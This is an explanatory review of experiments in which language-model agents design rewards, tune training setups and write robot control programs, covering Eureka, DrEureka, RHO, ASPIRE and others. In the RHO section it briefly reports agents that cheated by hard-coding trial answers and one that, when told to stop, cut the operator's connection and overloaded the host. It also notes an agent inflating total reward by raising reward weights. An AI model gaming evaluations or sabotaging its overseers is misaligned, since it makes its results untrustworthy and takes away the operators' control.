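# Evidence on whether language-model research agents can speed up progress in robotics and perception

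## How robots and vision systems are developed, and what an agent can do in that work

A policy is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers develop a policy by repeatedly writing code, running trials and looking at what failed. Most robots also depend on vision systems, which find objects in images or estimate how far away those objects are. Engineers develop these systems in much the same way.

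Language models can now do parts of this work, and in some experiments whole rounds of it. A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, reads the results and decides what to try next. Most research agents in robotics are coding agents, such as Claude Code or Codex, which are language models with a workspace for writing, running and debugging software. How much they could speed up the work depends on which steps take the most time, so this section follows one job from start to finish.

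### Teaching an arm to insert a pin

Pushing a pin into a tight hole is a basic skill in factory assembly, but it is hard because a tiny error in position jams the pin against the rim. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to do it with gaps as small as 0.02 mm. Their controller contains no language model, and the project is typical of conventional robot learning.

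The work starts with defining the task. In this case the gripper already holds the pin, and an attempt succeeds when the pin reaches a set depth with the right alignment. Small choices in the definition can change the results a lot. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a study of robots learning delicate assembly, one policy fitted a vent correctly in 84% of trials. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had also counted trials in which the robot pushed the lid through the opening.

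Next the robot needs somewhere to practise. On a real bench, someone or something has to do what engineers call a reset after every attempt, pulling the pin out and restoring the scene. The robot can instead practise in a simulator, which is physics software with a virtual arm, pin and hole. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, according to a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Ma and colleagues did all their training in simulation.

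Developers then choose a type of policy. Ma and colleagues used a neural network built only for insertion. It takes in the fingertip's position relative to the hole, the fingertip's speed and the force on it, and outputs a small movement 15 times a second. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a more general network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. In code-as-policy, a language model writes an ordinary program that controls the robot, and the program runs without the language model. To insert the pin, such a program might find the hole in a camera image, move the arm above it, and search in a spiral until the pin drops in.

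Programs like that use ready-made vision tools. A segmentation tool marks which pixels belong to an object, and a depth tool estimates how far away each pixel is. The program usually needs both because, as Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Agentic Robotics*, an outline in an image does not by itself give an object's position in the robot's own coordinates.

A neural network also has to learn its behaviour, either from demonstrations or from rewards. In behaviour cloning, a person steers the arm through the task several times and the network learns to copy the recorded movements. The recordings give it little guidance if it drifts into a situation that no demonstration covered. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and code called a reward function scores the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the expected total score over an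 attempt, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The reward function can decide whether anything gets learned at all. An existing design gave credit for bringing the whole pin closer to its final position at the bottom of the hole. Ma and colleagues tried it on a six-sided pin in simulation, and success stayed near zero throughout training, because the arm earned credit for pressing down before it had lined the pin up. Their replacement has roughly this form, leaving out the weight on each term:

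reward = sideways alignment + rotation alignment + (sideways gate × rotation gate × depth) + bonuses for depth reached − penalties for large or abrupt movements

The sideways gate shrinks smoothly toward zero as the pin moves off centre. The rotation gate is 1 when the pin's angle is within a set range and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore earns little reward for moving down until the pin is aligned. With this reward, the policy reached 98.2% success. The older reward reached 96.5% only after the researchers split training into two stages, the first with a shallower target.

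Diagnosis followed a similar pattern when performance on a tighter square hole declined late in training. The researchers linked the decline to jumpy force readings, which also affected how randomly the policy explored. They smoothed the readings and stopped them from affecting the amount of exploration, and the final success rate rose from 34.8% to 84.2%.

The real arm was used only after that. Across four pin shapes at the tightest fit, the policies succeeded in 75 of 80 real attempts, compared with 45 of 80 for versions without force sensing.

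### The sim-to-real gap

Those real attempts were necessary because a simulator only approximates reality. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when something developed in simulation runs on a physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues define it for a given policy as the absolute difference between its expected total reward in simulation and in reality, |J_sim − J_real|. They distinguish this gap from the mismatch between the two environments that causes it. A policy can tolerate many simulator errors without performing worse on the robot.

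Contact is especially hard to simulate accurately. Real materials deform, and friction changes as surfaces stick and slip, but simulators use simplified formulas to stay fast. Real cameras and motors also differ from their simulated versions, and parts wear. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting mistakes in the simulated physics, then be useless or even dangerous on a real arm.

A common remedy is to vary the simulation so much that the real world looks like one more variation. Ma and colleagues changed the friction and the controller's stiffness between attempts, added noise to the sensors, and shifted the reported position of the hole. Before the real tests, a person still had to guide the arm by hand to record where the hole was.

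### Which steps are open to an agent

Much of this work is done in code, and an agent can in principle do all of that part. The rest needs a robot, a person or time.

| Step | Work that is code | Work that needs hardware, time or people |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Success test, safety limits | A decision about what counts as success |
| Build a simulator or reset the scene | Scene files, physics settings, reset scripts | Measuring real parts; putting the pin back after each real attempt |
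| Choose a policy type | Network design or program structure | Very little |
| Write a reward or collect demonstrations | Reward function | A person steering the arm |
| Train | Launching, watching and stopping runs | Computer time in simulation; robot hours on a bench |
| Test | Scoring scripts | Real trials at the speed of the arm |
| Diagnose and revise | Reading logs and video, editing code | Repairs and recalibration |

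How the work is divided depends heavily on where training happens. Ma and colleagues trained in simulation, so they could rewrite a reward and start again without touching a robot. Training on a physical arm takes far more human attention. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a widely used method in which people demonstrate the task and then correct the robot while it practises, stepping in when the arm gets stuck, wanders off or is about to hit something. *RESET* (2026), which argues for simulation, points out that practice on hardware also puts hours of wear on the robot and needs reset equipment and success checks made for that particular robot.

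Testing needs a verifier, which is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. An agent can write one, but *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the model that proposed an action shouldn't also judge it. For example, a model can report that a pin is in its hole when it isn't.

Vision research has fewer of these obstacles. Once people have collected and labelled the images, an agent can redesign a network, train it and test it on images not used during development, entirely in software. Aljalbout and colleagues credit large shared datasets with much of the progress in computer vision and language processing. Robotics can't rely on fixed datasets in the same way, because a robot's actions affect what it observes next.

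### Autoresearch

The simplest way to hand the coding steps to an agent is autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits code, runs an experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The name comes from a small public project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In that project, which does not involve robots, the agent works on code that trains a small language model on one graphics chip (Karpathy, 2026, *autoresearch*). A person writes the instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only a second file, which contains the training code. A third file prepares the data and computes the score, a single number for how well the model predicts text set aside for testing. Each run lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

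*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own two-day trial, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fewer than 3% of the experiments succeeded, but each took few resources. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because the agent made hundreds of attempts against the same score. The 20 changes together also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, which is stronger evidence that they help.

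Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs. He replied that the older searches were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The agent was tuning a different, much smaller model, not improving itself. Karpathy also claimed more broadly that agents can do this for any measure that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently. A test with a simulated pin may meet that condition, but one with a real pin often doesn't if each training run takes hours of supervised robot time.

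The loop gets messier even in simulation. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Anthropic's Claude run more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough ground. Many early runs froze, and the agent tried several explanations before tracing the trouble to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. It later borrowed four reward terms from public code. One late run earned a higher total reward than the best run (174 against 153) because the agent had raised the weights on some rewards, but it followed speed commands less accurately. Total reward is a poor measure of progress when the agent can change how it is calculated, which is a good reason for Karpathy's locked file. People still chose the broad direction of each phase. The study is evidence that an agent can do this work, but it has no controlled comparison with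 human researchers, so it leaves open whether the agent is faster.

### Doing research on a robot and steering one

A language model can also control a robot directly, choosing each movement during the task. This differs from research because the model must run for every decision. A research agent can work for hours on a policy, which then runs without the agent as a small, fast program or network.

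Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested live steering with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, which put it above all 40 publicly ranked robot policies. It did best on tasks that required understanding instructions and much worse on those that required precision. It never succeeded at a tube-insertion task, for which the best specialised policy had a 59.3% success rate.

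Speed is another problem. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a 30-second walking run took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours of waiting. The simulated physics was paused during that time, which would not be possible with a real robot.

Results like these measure how well a model controls a robot, and they are weak evidence of how well it would do research. A model that does badly at an insertion task when it controls the arm directly might still write a good reward function for that task.

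### Four meanings of "speed up"

Discussions of agents speeding up robotics conflate four claims: that a task takes less of an engineer's time, that it takes less elapsed time, that the finished policy works better, and that the whole field advances faster. Any of these can be true without the others, as robot-learning papers that don't involve research agents show.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the person who corrects the robot during practice with automatic rules built from a single demonstration. This mainly reduced the attention needed from people, though they still labelled which attempts had succeeded. Training took no longer than with HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) kept the human corrections and cut the elapsed time.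 On a real USB insertion task, one of its variants reached 96% success in about an hour, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach its highest success rate. The force sensing that Ma and colleagues added improved the finished policy, but that improvement does not show how long the research took.

Showing that agents speed up progress across the field would require evidence that new abilities arrive sooner across many tasks and laboratories. Saving time on individual tasks may not have that effect if physical trials still limit how fast research can move.

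Cross-domain bootstrapping is the claim that progress in language models speeds up progress in another field, here robotics and perception, through automated research. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies human supervision and engineering as a central bottleneck in teaching robots dexterous skills. Coding agents could take over much of that work. Each better language model would then speed up work on robots, even if it wasn't built for that purpose.

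## Experiments in which language models write reward functions

A reward function is a short program, but people find it hard to write well. A robot that starts out moving at random may never finish its task, so if it is rewarded only for finishing, it may have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add partial credit, but this lets the robot earn reward in ways they didn't intend. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that has to push a heavy package to a target. If the reward depends mainly on the package getting there, the robot may learn to throw it. Extra terms can discourage throwing, but each one needs a weight, and too much weight on any one goal can make the robot's behaviour unstable.

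*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. The paper's system, Eureka, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to do this trial and error.

### How Eureka works

Eureka is not a research agent in the full sense, because people fixed the procedure in advance and the model writes only the reward. The procedure goes like this:

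1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do. It does not see any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains a separate policy on each working reward in parallel simulation.
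4. A fixed measure of the task, F, scores each policy. F might be the distance covered, or simply whether a door opened. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward with a log of its training, which lists F and the value of each reward term at several points. It then writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasts five rounds and produces 80 reward functions. For each task, the researchers ran five separate searches, which produced up to 400 reward functions.

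This is one optimisation nested inside another. Write π_R for the policy that training produces from a reward function R:

inner problem: adjust the policy to maximise its expected total reward under R; the result is π_R

outer problem: find the R that maximises F(π_R)

The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the outer problem is a search through programs. Testing each program requires solving the entire inner problem again. F can be a simple check for success because no policy has to learn from it directly.

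The training log gives GPT-4 something more specific to work on than a score. In one search on the humanoid task, its reward added an exponential of the robot's speed to an exponential of its torso height. The log showed the speed term climbing from about 1 to more than 200 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a cost for effort:

```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 5)
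posture = exp(torso_height / 10)
effort  = exp(size_of_action / 5)
reward  = speed + posture - effort
```

Dividing the velocity by 5 stopped the speed term from swamping the other one. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

### What Eureka achieved

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 came from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. Eureka matched or beat the expert human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The paper's main result, that Eureka beat expert human rewards on 83% of tasks, counts ties as wins.

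The paper also reports an average improvement of 52%, based on this score:

normalised score = (Eureka's result − sparse result) / |human result − sparse result|

The sparse result comes from training directly on F. A score of 1 means Eureka did as well as the human reward. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few scores were extreme, such as almost 12 for one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet.

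When GPT-4 was given only F and not the values of the separate reward terms, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 rewards at once gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16, so revision helped even with the same number of attempts. The older GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

The most striking demonstration was a simulated five-fingered hand that spun a pen. The researchers first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn the pen to random angles, then continued training it on a sequence of angles that made up a spin. The resulting policy completed many spins in a row, while neither the first stage alone nor training on spins from scratch produced a single one. The researchers chose this two-stage plan themselves.

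### How strong the human baselines were

The human rewards had some advantages. Active researchers who designed the tasks had written them, and Eureka used training settings that earlier developers had tuned for those rewards. Some were still poor, such as the one for pouring from a kettle, which led to success only 11% of the time. One round of revision by Eureka raised that to 91%.

The experiment also compared the best result of a large search with one existing reward per task. It doesn't show what an expert could do with 400 training runs and the same logs, and it doesn't measure the engineering time saved. Eureka is good evidence that a language model could improve the finished policy, but that is only one sense of "speed up".

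The computing was substantial but within reach of a university laboratory. A search of 80 rewards took less than a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or at most 2.4 chip-hours per reward and 40 chip-days for all five searches on a task. Some of that computing was wasted, since *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found pairs of rewards in the same Eureka batch that did the same thing under different variable names.

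Eureka also needs someone to supply F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot decide what good performance means. This problem arose with the running humanoid. In one experiment, a person's typed comments replaced the automatic log, and 20 volunteers compared videos of the results. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower and so did worse on F.

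### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

An earlier 2023 method, Language to Rewards, gave the model much less freedom. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the model first turns the user's instruction into a structured description of the motion, then sets the weights of reward terms that people have already written. A planner works out the robot's movements during the task, so there is no policy to train. In the Eureka researchers' tests, an adapted version did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on complicated ones.

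Text2Reward, published in 2024, writes complete reward code from an instruction and a simplified description of the environment. It sends error messages back to the model until the code runs, and a person can watch the robot and suggest changes. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports a success rate of over 94% for Text2Reward on new locomotion tasks.

### DrEureka's step to physical robots

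*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy from plain Eureka made no forward progress on a real four-legged robot. Simulated robots can often score higher by straining their motors or moving unnaturally, so a search based on simulation scores tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

DrEureka first prompts GPT-4 for a reward that also encourages smooth, stable movement. It trains a policy on that reward, then tests the policy in simulations that change one physical property at a time, such as friction, to find the range of values over which it still works. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary during final training and by how much, within those ranges. This automates the usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap.

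The researchers produced 16 such policies and tested them on a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, and the best reached 1.83. An existing human-designed setup reached 1.32. The average is the fairer comparison, because finding DrEureka's best policy required testing all 16 on the robot.

Much of the gain seems to have come from the choice of physics ranges rather than the reward. With DrEureka's reward but the human-designed physics ranges, the robot reached 1.35 metres per second, almost the same speed as with the fully human design. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the simulator tests, 15 of the 16 policies moved in jerky and dangerous ways, and many tripped the motors' protective cut-off. Random choices within the tested ranges gave 0.98 metres per second, so GPT-4's judgement helped too.

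Results with a robot hand were less consistent. The task was to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, or about one and a half full turns, compared with 3.24 for the human design. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only about 16 seconds, while the human design never dropped it.

Researchers also tried DrEureka on a task with no existing design, walking on an inflated yoga ball. In the laboratory, with a person holding a strap to catch it, the robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes. This shows that the method can work on a new task, but no engineer worked on the same task for comparison. The only timing comparison was with other software. DrEureka took 3 hours on the walking task, while two older methods of tuning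 the physics took 10 and 20 hours. In later experiments, agents also wrote the success checks for physical trials.

### What later studies changed

Some successors to Eureka changed how the system judges a policy. Lee and colleagues built RDA, which replaces Eureka's numerical log with a model that evaluates videos. RDA splits an instruction into steps, such as standing behind a package and keeping contact with it. The model scores each step, explains what went wrong and revises the reward. Lee and colleagues also re-ran Eureka with GPT-5 and the same computing budget. Both systems beat human-written rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, but only RDA solved the hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger.

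In the package task, Eureka's humanoid delivered the package by kicking or throwing it, while RDA's pushed it as instructed. The two systems had similar success rates on the humanoid tasks, so those rates did not show this difference. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored how well policies followed instructions, so those scores are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

Other successors to Eureka changed how it searches for rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps a branching tree of earlier rewards instead of refining only the best one from the latest round, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards. Many of these papers use Eureka as a baseline, but often in a modified form. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for instance, the Eureka-style baseline uses a far stronger model than the original but tries only four rewards.

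| Version of Eureka | Model | Rewards per search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 | 80, with five searches per task |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5 | 20 or 40 |
| *MLREF* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | Claude Opus 5 | 40 |
| *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, is the best controlled comparison so far. It tested six published methods, including Eureka, RDA and RF-Agent, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and all but one method had nearly the same training budget. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward functions side by side, did best overall, and no other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped.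 Most of the design ideas in this literature may therefore matter less than the individual papers suggest.

The study also found more mixed results from revision than Eureka did. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, writing 16 rewards all at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on three harder tasks, including inserting a peg. Opus 5 may already write good enough rewards for the easier tasks on the first attempt. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The search still took significant computing time, with 40 rewards on the humanoid tasks requiring about 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or roughly 35 minutes per reward.

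High scores often came with unwanted behaviour. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a simulated robot scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Video judges like RDA's can't fully solve this problem, because force is hard to see. Opus 5's ratings were also least accurate for the policies with the highest scores, where telling good from very good matters most to a search.

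### Agents that edit the whole training setup

All these methods change the training algorithm little or not at all. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems that revise it as well. In work on GR00T 2, Nvidia's general-purpose robot model, an agent detected from the logs that one network was predicting future rewards badly, and replaced it with a comparison between attempts at the same task. Over about 35 days, the agent's best training method raised success on simulated household tasks by 10 percentage points. The model had already seen those tasks, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

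In their March 2026 quadruped study, Khandelwal and Gupta let Claude edit a similarly wide range of things. Claude ran its experiments in 14 batches in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator, on a computer with four graphics chips. It changed reward weights, terrain, the number of simulated robots and the code that started the simulator. It also stopped frozen runs and abandoned one of two training methods after repeated failures.

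The robot's lowest error in following speed commands fell from 0.38 in the third batch to 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth. In that best run, 97% of attempts lasted the full time without a fall. The agent made the later gains by changing one weight at a time and then combining the changes that worked. For example, it halved the reward for a regular gait and increased the penalty for holding the body at the wrong height. The last two batches brought no further improvement.

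Much of the work was debugging. Khandelwal and Gupta list the agent's eight most important decisions, four of which dealt with freezes or software faults. Eureka can change only the reward, so it could not have fixed these. The agent's main diagnosis, that boxes and stair-like shapes caused the freezes, was at best partly right. Many runs still froze after it removed them, and the eleventh batch was the first in which every run finished. Removing those obstacles also made the ground easier, which may account for some of the improvement.

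The evidence that the result is reliable is weaker than it looks. The paper reports five reproductions of the best run but names only three runs, including the original. The original and the final repeat have identical rewards and errors to the last reported digit, as would be expected if they used the same random seed. If they did, the repeat is little evidence that the settings would work with another seed. The agent also chose its settings using the same error measure that the paper reports, with no separate test and no trial on a physical robot. The study describes in detail what an agent can do on one project, but it can't show how often an agent would succeed on others.

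## Experiments in which agents write and revise robot control programs

A language model can also write the robot's controller directly instead of a reward function, as in code-as-policy. This approach doesn't require training a network, so testing a change takes only as long as running a few trials. A person or an agent can also read the program to find out why it failed.

The approach takes its name from Code as Policies, a 2022 system that turned an instruction into a Python program in one go. The program could branch and loop, but it could recover only from mistakes that its code was written to handle. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaP-X* that early systems of this kind also relied on powerful functions written by people, such as one that stacked a list of objects in order. The model has little left to work out when it can call a function like that.

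### From one attempt to a loop

*Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and revise programs that steer a simulated wheeled robot around obstacles. One model wrote the controller, a set of tests checked it for software errors, collisions and failure to reach the goal, and a second model used the test report to edit the code or the prompt. GPT-4o failed on the first attempt in all five runs, but every run had passed by the 15th round. The newer GPT-5.2 passed on the first attempt in two of five runs and never needed more than five rounds. The tests that guided the repairs were also used to judge success, so the study doesn't show how the controllers would do on a new map.

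Fu and colleagues describe a failed grasp in more detail. A simulated arm had to take a green cube off a red one and then pick up the red one. The first program asked a ready-made function where to grip the red cube, and moved there without checking the answer. The log contained two positions, in metres from the robot's base:

red cube: (0.69, 0.12, −0.09)

proposed grasp: (0.04, 0.09, −0.04)

The model compared them and concluded that the proposed grasp was wrong. It was only about 10 cm from the robot's own base, while the cube was about 70 cm away. The model then added a check, which in simplified form looks like this:

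```
grasp = propose_grasp("red cube")
if distance_from_base(grasp) < 0.2:
    grasp = straight_down_onto(red_cube)
```

This repair covers only the fault that had just occurred. A wrong grasp 30 cm from the base would still pass. When several models drafted the program and another model combined the drafts, the first version already included a fallback for a failed grasp search.

### How much the supplied functions matter

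Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. They varied the functions the models could call. In the easiest setting, one function returned an object's exact position from the simulator. In the next, it estimated the position from camera images. In the hardest settings, the models could call only the components of those functions, including a segmentation tool, a grasp planner and a solver that converts a hand position into joint angles. Average success fell as the functions became more basic. With the most basic functions and a single attempt, no model's programs matched those written by human experts.

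Much of the difference disappeared when the models could revise their code during a trial. Most models did better when they could read the program's printed output. Adding raw camera images made results worse, but a second model's written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues' system, CaP-Agent0, combined these descriptions with a library of useful functions and several drafts of each program. Using only basic functions, it roughly matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

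CaP-Agent0 needs language models throughout each trial. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, note that it can call them up to 66 times per trial, and that its average success rate drops from 68% to 24% when it gets only one attempt. Their own system revises its program before the trial, so that the finished program can run without them.

### Searching through many programs

RHO builds on evolutionary program search, which Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made well known. Such systems keep a pool of programs, use a language model to write variations on the better ones, run the results and keep those that score best. FunSearch evolved short pieces of code for problems in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve extended the method to a wider range of scientific problems. These systems work best when a computer can score each program reliably. For example, a computer can check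 whether a mathematical construction meets the required conditions, and repeating the check gives the same answer.

A robot program can succeed once and fail the next time because an object starts in a different place or the camera estimate is slightly off. If two versions of a program each succeed half the time and a search compares them on two independent trials each, the second version will beat the first by luck 31% of the time. The system also has to determine whether each trial succeeded. In simulation, it can read the object's final position directly, but on a real robot it has to infer that position from sensors.

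RHO evolves a whole folder of code, because fixing a grasp may mean changing how the program finds an object, moves the arm and retries, all at once. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an earlier version and gives a coding agent its code and a record of its failures.
2. The agent edits any of the files, and can run the program in the simulator as it works.
3. A separate scorer runs the old and new versions on the same small batch of trials. The new version normally survives only if its total reward is higher.
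4. Survivors face a larger set of trials. The system keeps versions that do best on particular trials, even if their average is poor.

The fourth step matters because the batches in step 3 were very small. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that the search made little progress with batches of more than two trials.

With GPT-5.5, 200 rounds cost $2,821. The final program, which ran without a language model, succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%) on the seven CaP-X tasks. The search had used 70 of those trials, and the program's success rate on them was also 70%, so there is little sign of overfitting. RHO beat CaP-Agent0 on passing an object between arms (86% against 20%) but did worse on restacking cubes (54% against 89%), and it fitted a nut onto a peg only once in 100 trials.

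A single coding session with no length limit produced a program that reached 30%. That session cost about $3, so the comparison doesn't show whether evolution beats spending $2,821 on many separate sessions. An experiment called SEAR controls for such differences in the number of attempts.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tested RHO on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of familiar tasks with the objects moved or the instructions changed. RHO developed its program on the original tasks and scored 45% on the altered ones, compared with 18% for CaP-Agent0 and 13% for the VLA π0.5.

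In early runs, agents cheated by writing answers to individual trials into the code. After the researchers told one agent to stop, it cut the operator's remote connection and overloaded the host computer. The researchers then isolated the agents from the scoring code.

### Saving repairs for later tasks

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a system that reuses what it learns from one task on the next. For every call to a vision, planning or movement function, it records the inputs, the result and camera images from before and after. In one simulated task, a robot found a radio on a table but couldn't get to it. The record showed that vision had worked, but the planner kept rejecting the destination because it was too close to the table. The agent changed the program to try approaching from other directions. Once a second agent reproduces a repair, ASPIRE saves it as a skill, a short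 note describing the problem and the fix, sometimes with a sketch of the code.

With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE reached a 72% success rate on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 18% for CaP-Agent0. The agent developed each program on 15 layouts, and the researchers tested the program on 50 others. Most of the gain came from the detailed records. The success rate was 14% without them, 62% with them, and 72% when the system also used evolutionary search.

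The saved skills also helped with unfamiliar tasks. On longer tasks with no debugging allowed, success rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with skills from 90 earlier tasks. But more skills didn't always help. On one version of a stove task, success was 68% with skills from 50 tasks and 26% with skills from 90.

Skills from simulation also reduced the work of programming a real two-armed robot. With a relevant skill, GPT-5.5 used 6.6 million tokens to get its first success at lifting a soda can, compared with 61.9 million without it. The resulting program succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without the skill. On a drawer task, the agent produced no working program without a skill, but with one it wrote a program that succeeded in 11 of 20 trials. The experiment covered only three tasks, which is too few to estimate a typical saving, and token counts don't include the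 time spent on robot trials.

Changing only the language model raised success on ten tasks with moved objects from 56% with Opus 4.6 to 99% with Opus 5.5. This is the result most directly relevant to cross-domain bootstrapping. Opus 5 reached 91% at about $60 per task, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 99% at $12. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 99% across all 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks.

Newer models may have seen these public benchmarks in training, but some of their solutions differed from the human demonstrations. For example, a person demonstrated getting a book under a low shelf by tilting it and sliding it in. Opus 5.5's program instead knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked 68% of the time, while Opus 4.6's program never succeeded.

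### Planning which object to move first

Harder problems combine task planning with motion planning. A robot may have to move one block to reach another, and putting the first in the wrong place can make the second unreachable. Conventional planners for these problems need people to describe the possible actions and write methods for generating movements.

Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested whether coding agents could do without that preparation. For each of 28 simulated environments, an agent got a task description, access to the simulator and $20 of model use. The researchers then froze its program and tested it on 100 new arrangements, repeating the process five times. Human-built planners were available for 16 of the environments and averaged 47% on them. On the same 16, programs by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56%, compared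 with 82% for Claude Opus 5 and 95% for GPT-6 Astra.

The agents designed their own small experiments. In one environment, the simulator did not report the position of the robot's hand, so an agent had the robot hold a cube as a marker and moved the arm around. It used the cube's positions to correct its model of the arm, reducing the typical error from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. In another environment, the robot had to fetch a hard-to-reach block. An agent added code that made the robot try a spare block on a distant table after failed attempts, and success on new arrangements rose from 15% to 56%.

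Merler and colleagues also ran an older method in which a model revises its program but can't choose its own tests. Using this method, with the same budget and access to the simulator's source code, Opus 5 averaged 28% across all 28 environments. As an agent, it averaged 84% with the source code and 74% without it. Choosing and running experiments seems to help a lot, although the researchers also turned off extended reasoning in the older method. The agents still struggled with some tasks that involved sweeping or pouring many small objects.

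### Models that steer the robot live

Some recent systems keep the language model in charge throughout the task. Their success rates are mainly evidence of how well these systems control robots, not of how quickly an agent could develop a policy that runs without the model.

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the standard software interface that engineers use to operate robots, along with documentation and a few basic tools. The agent wrote and ran code throughout each trial. It averaged 99% on the CaP-X tasks, but these all ran in simulation, with the clock paused while the model was processing.

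| System | Language model | Does the model run during test trials? | Average success on the seven CaP-X tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by human experts | None | No | 83% |
| CaP-Agent0 | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 68% |
| RHO | GPT-5.5 | No | 70% |
| ASPIRE | Opus 4.6 | No | 81% |
| ASPIRE | Opus 5.5 | No | 100% |
| OpenRUA | Opus 5 | Yes | 99% |

Much of OpenRUA's lead over the first ASPIRE result may come from its newer model. Chu and colleagues say OpenRUA succeeded at fitting a nut onto a peg because it had force readings, which ASPIRE's supplied functions did not provide. But ASPIRE's success rate on that task rose from 9% to 100% when Lu and colleagues switched to Opus 5.5 and kept the same functions.

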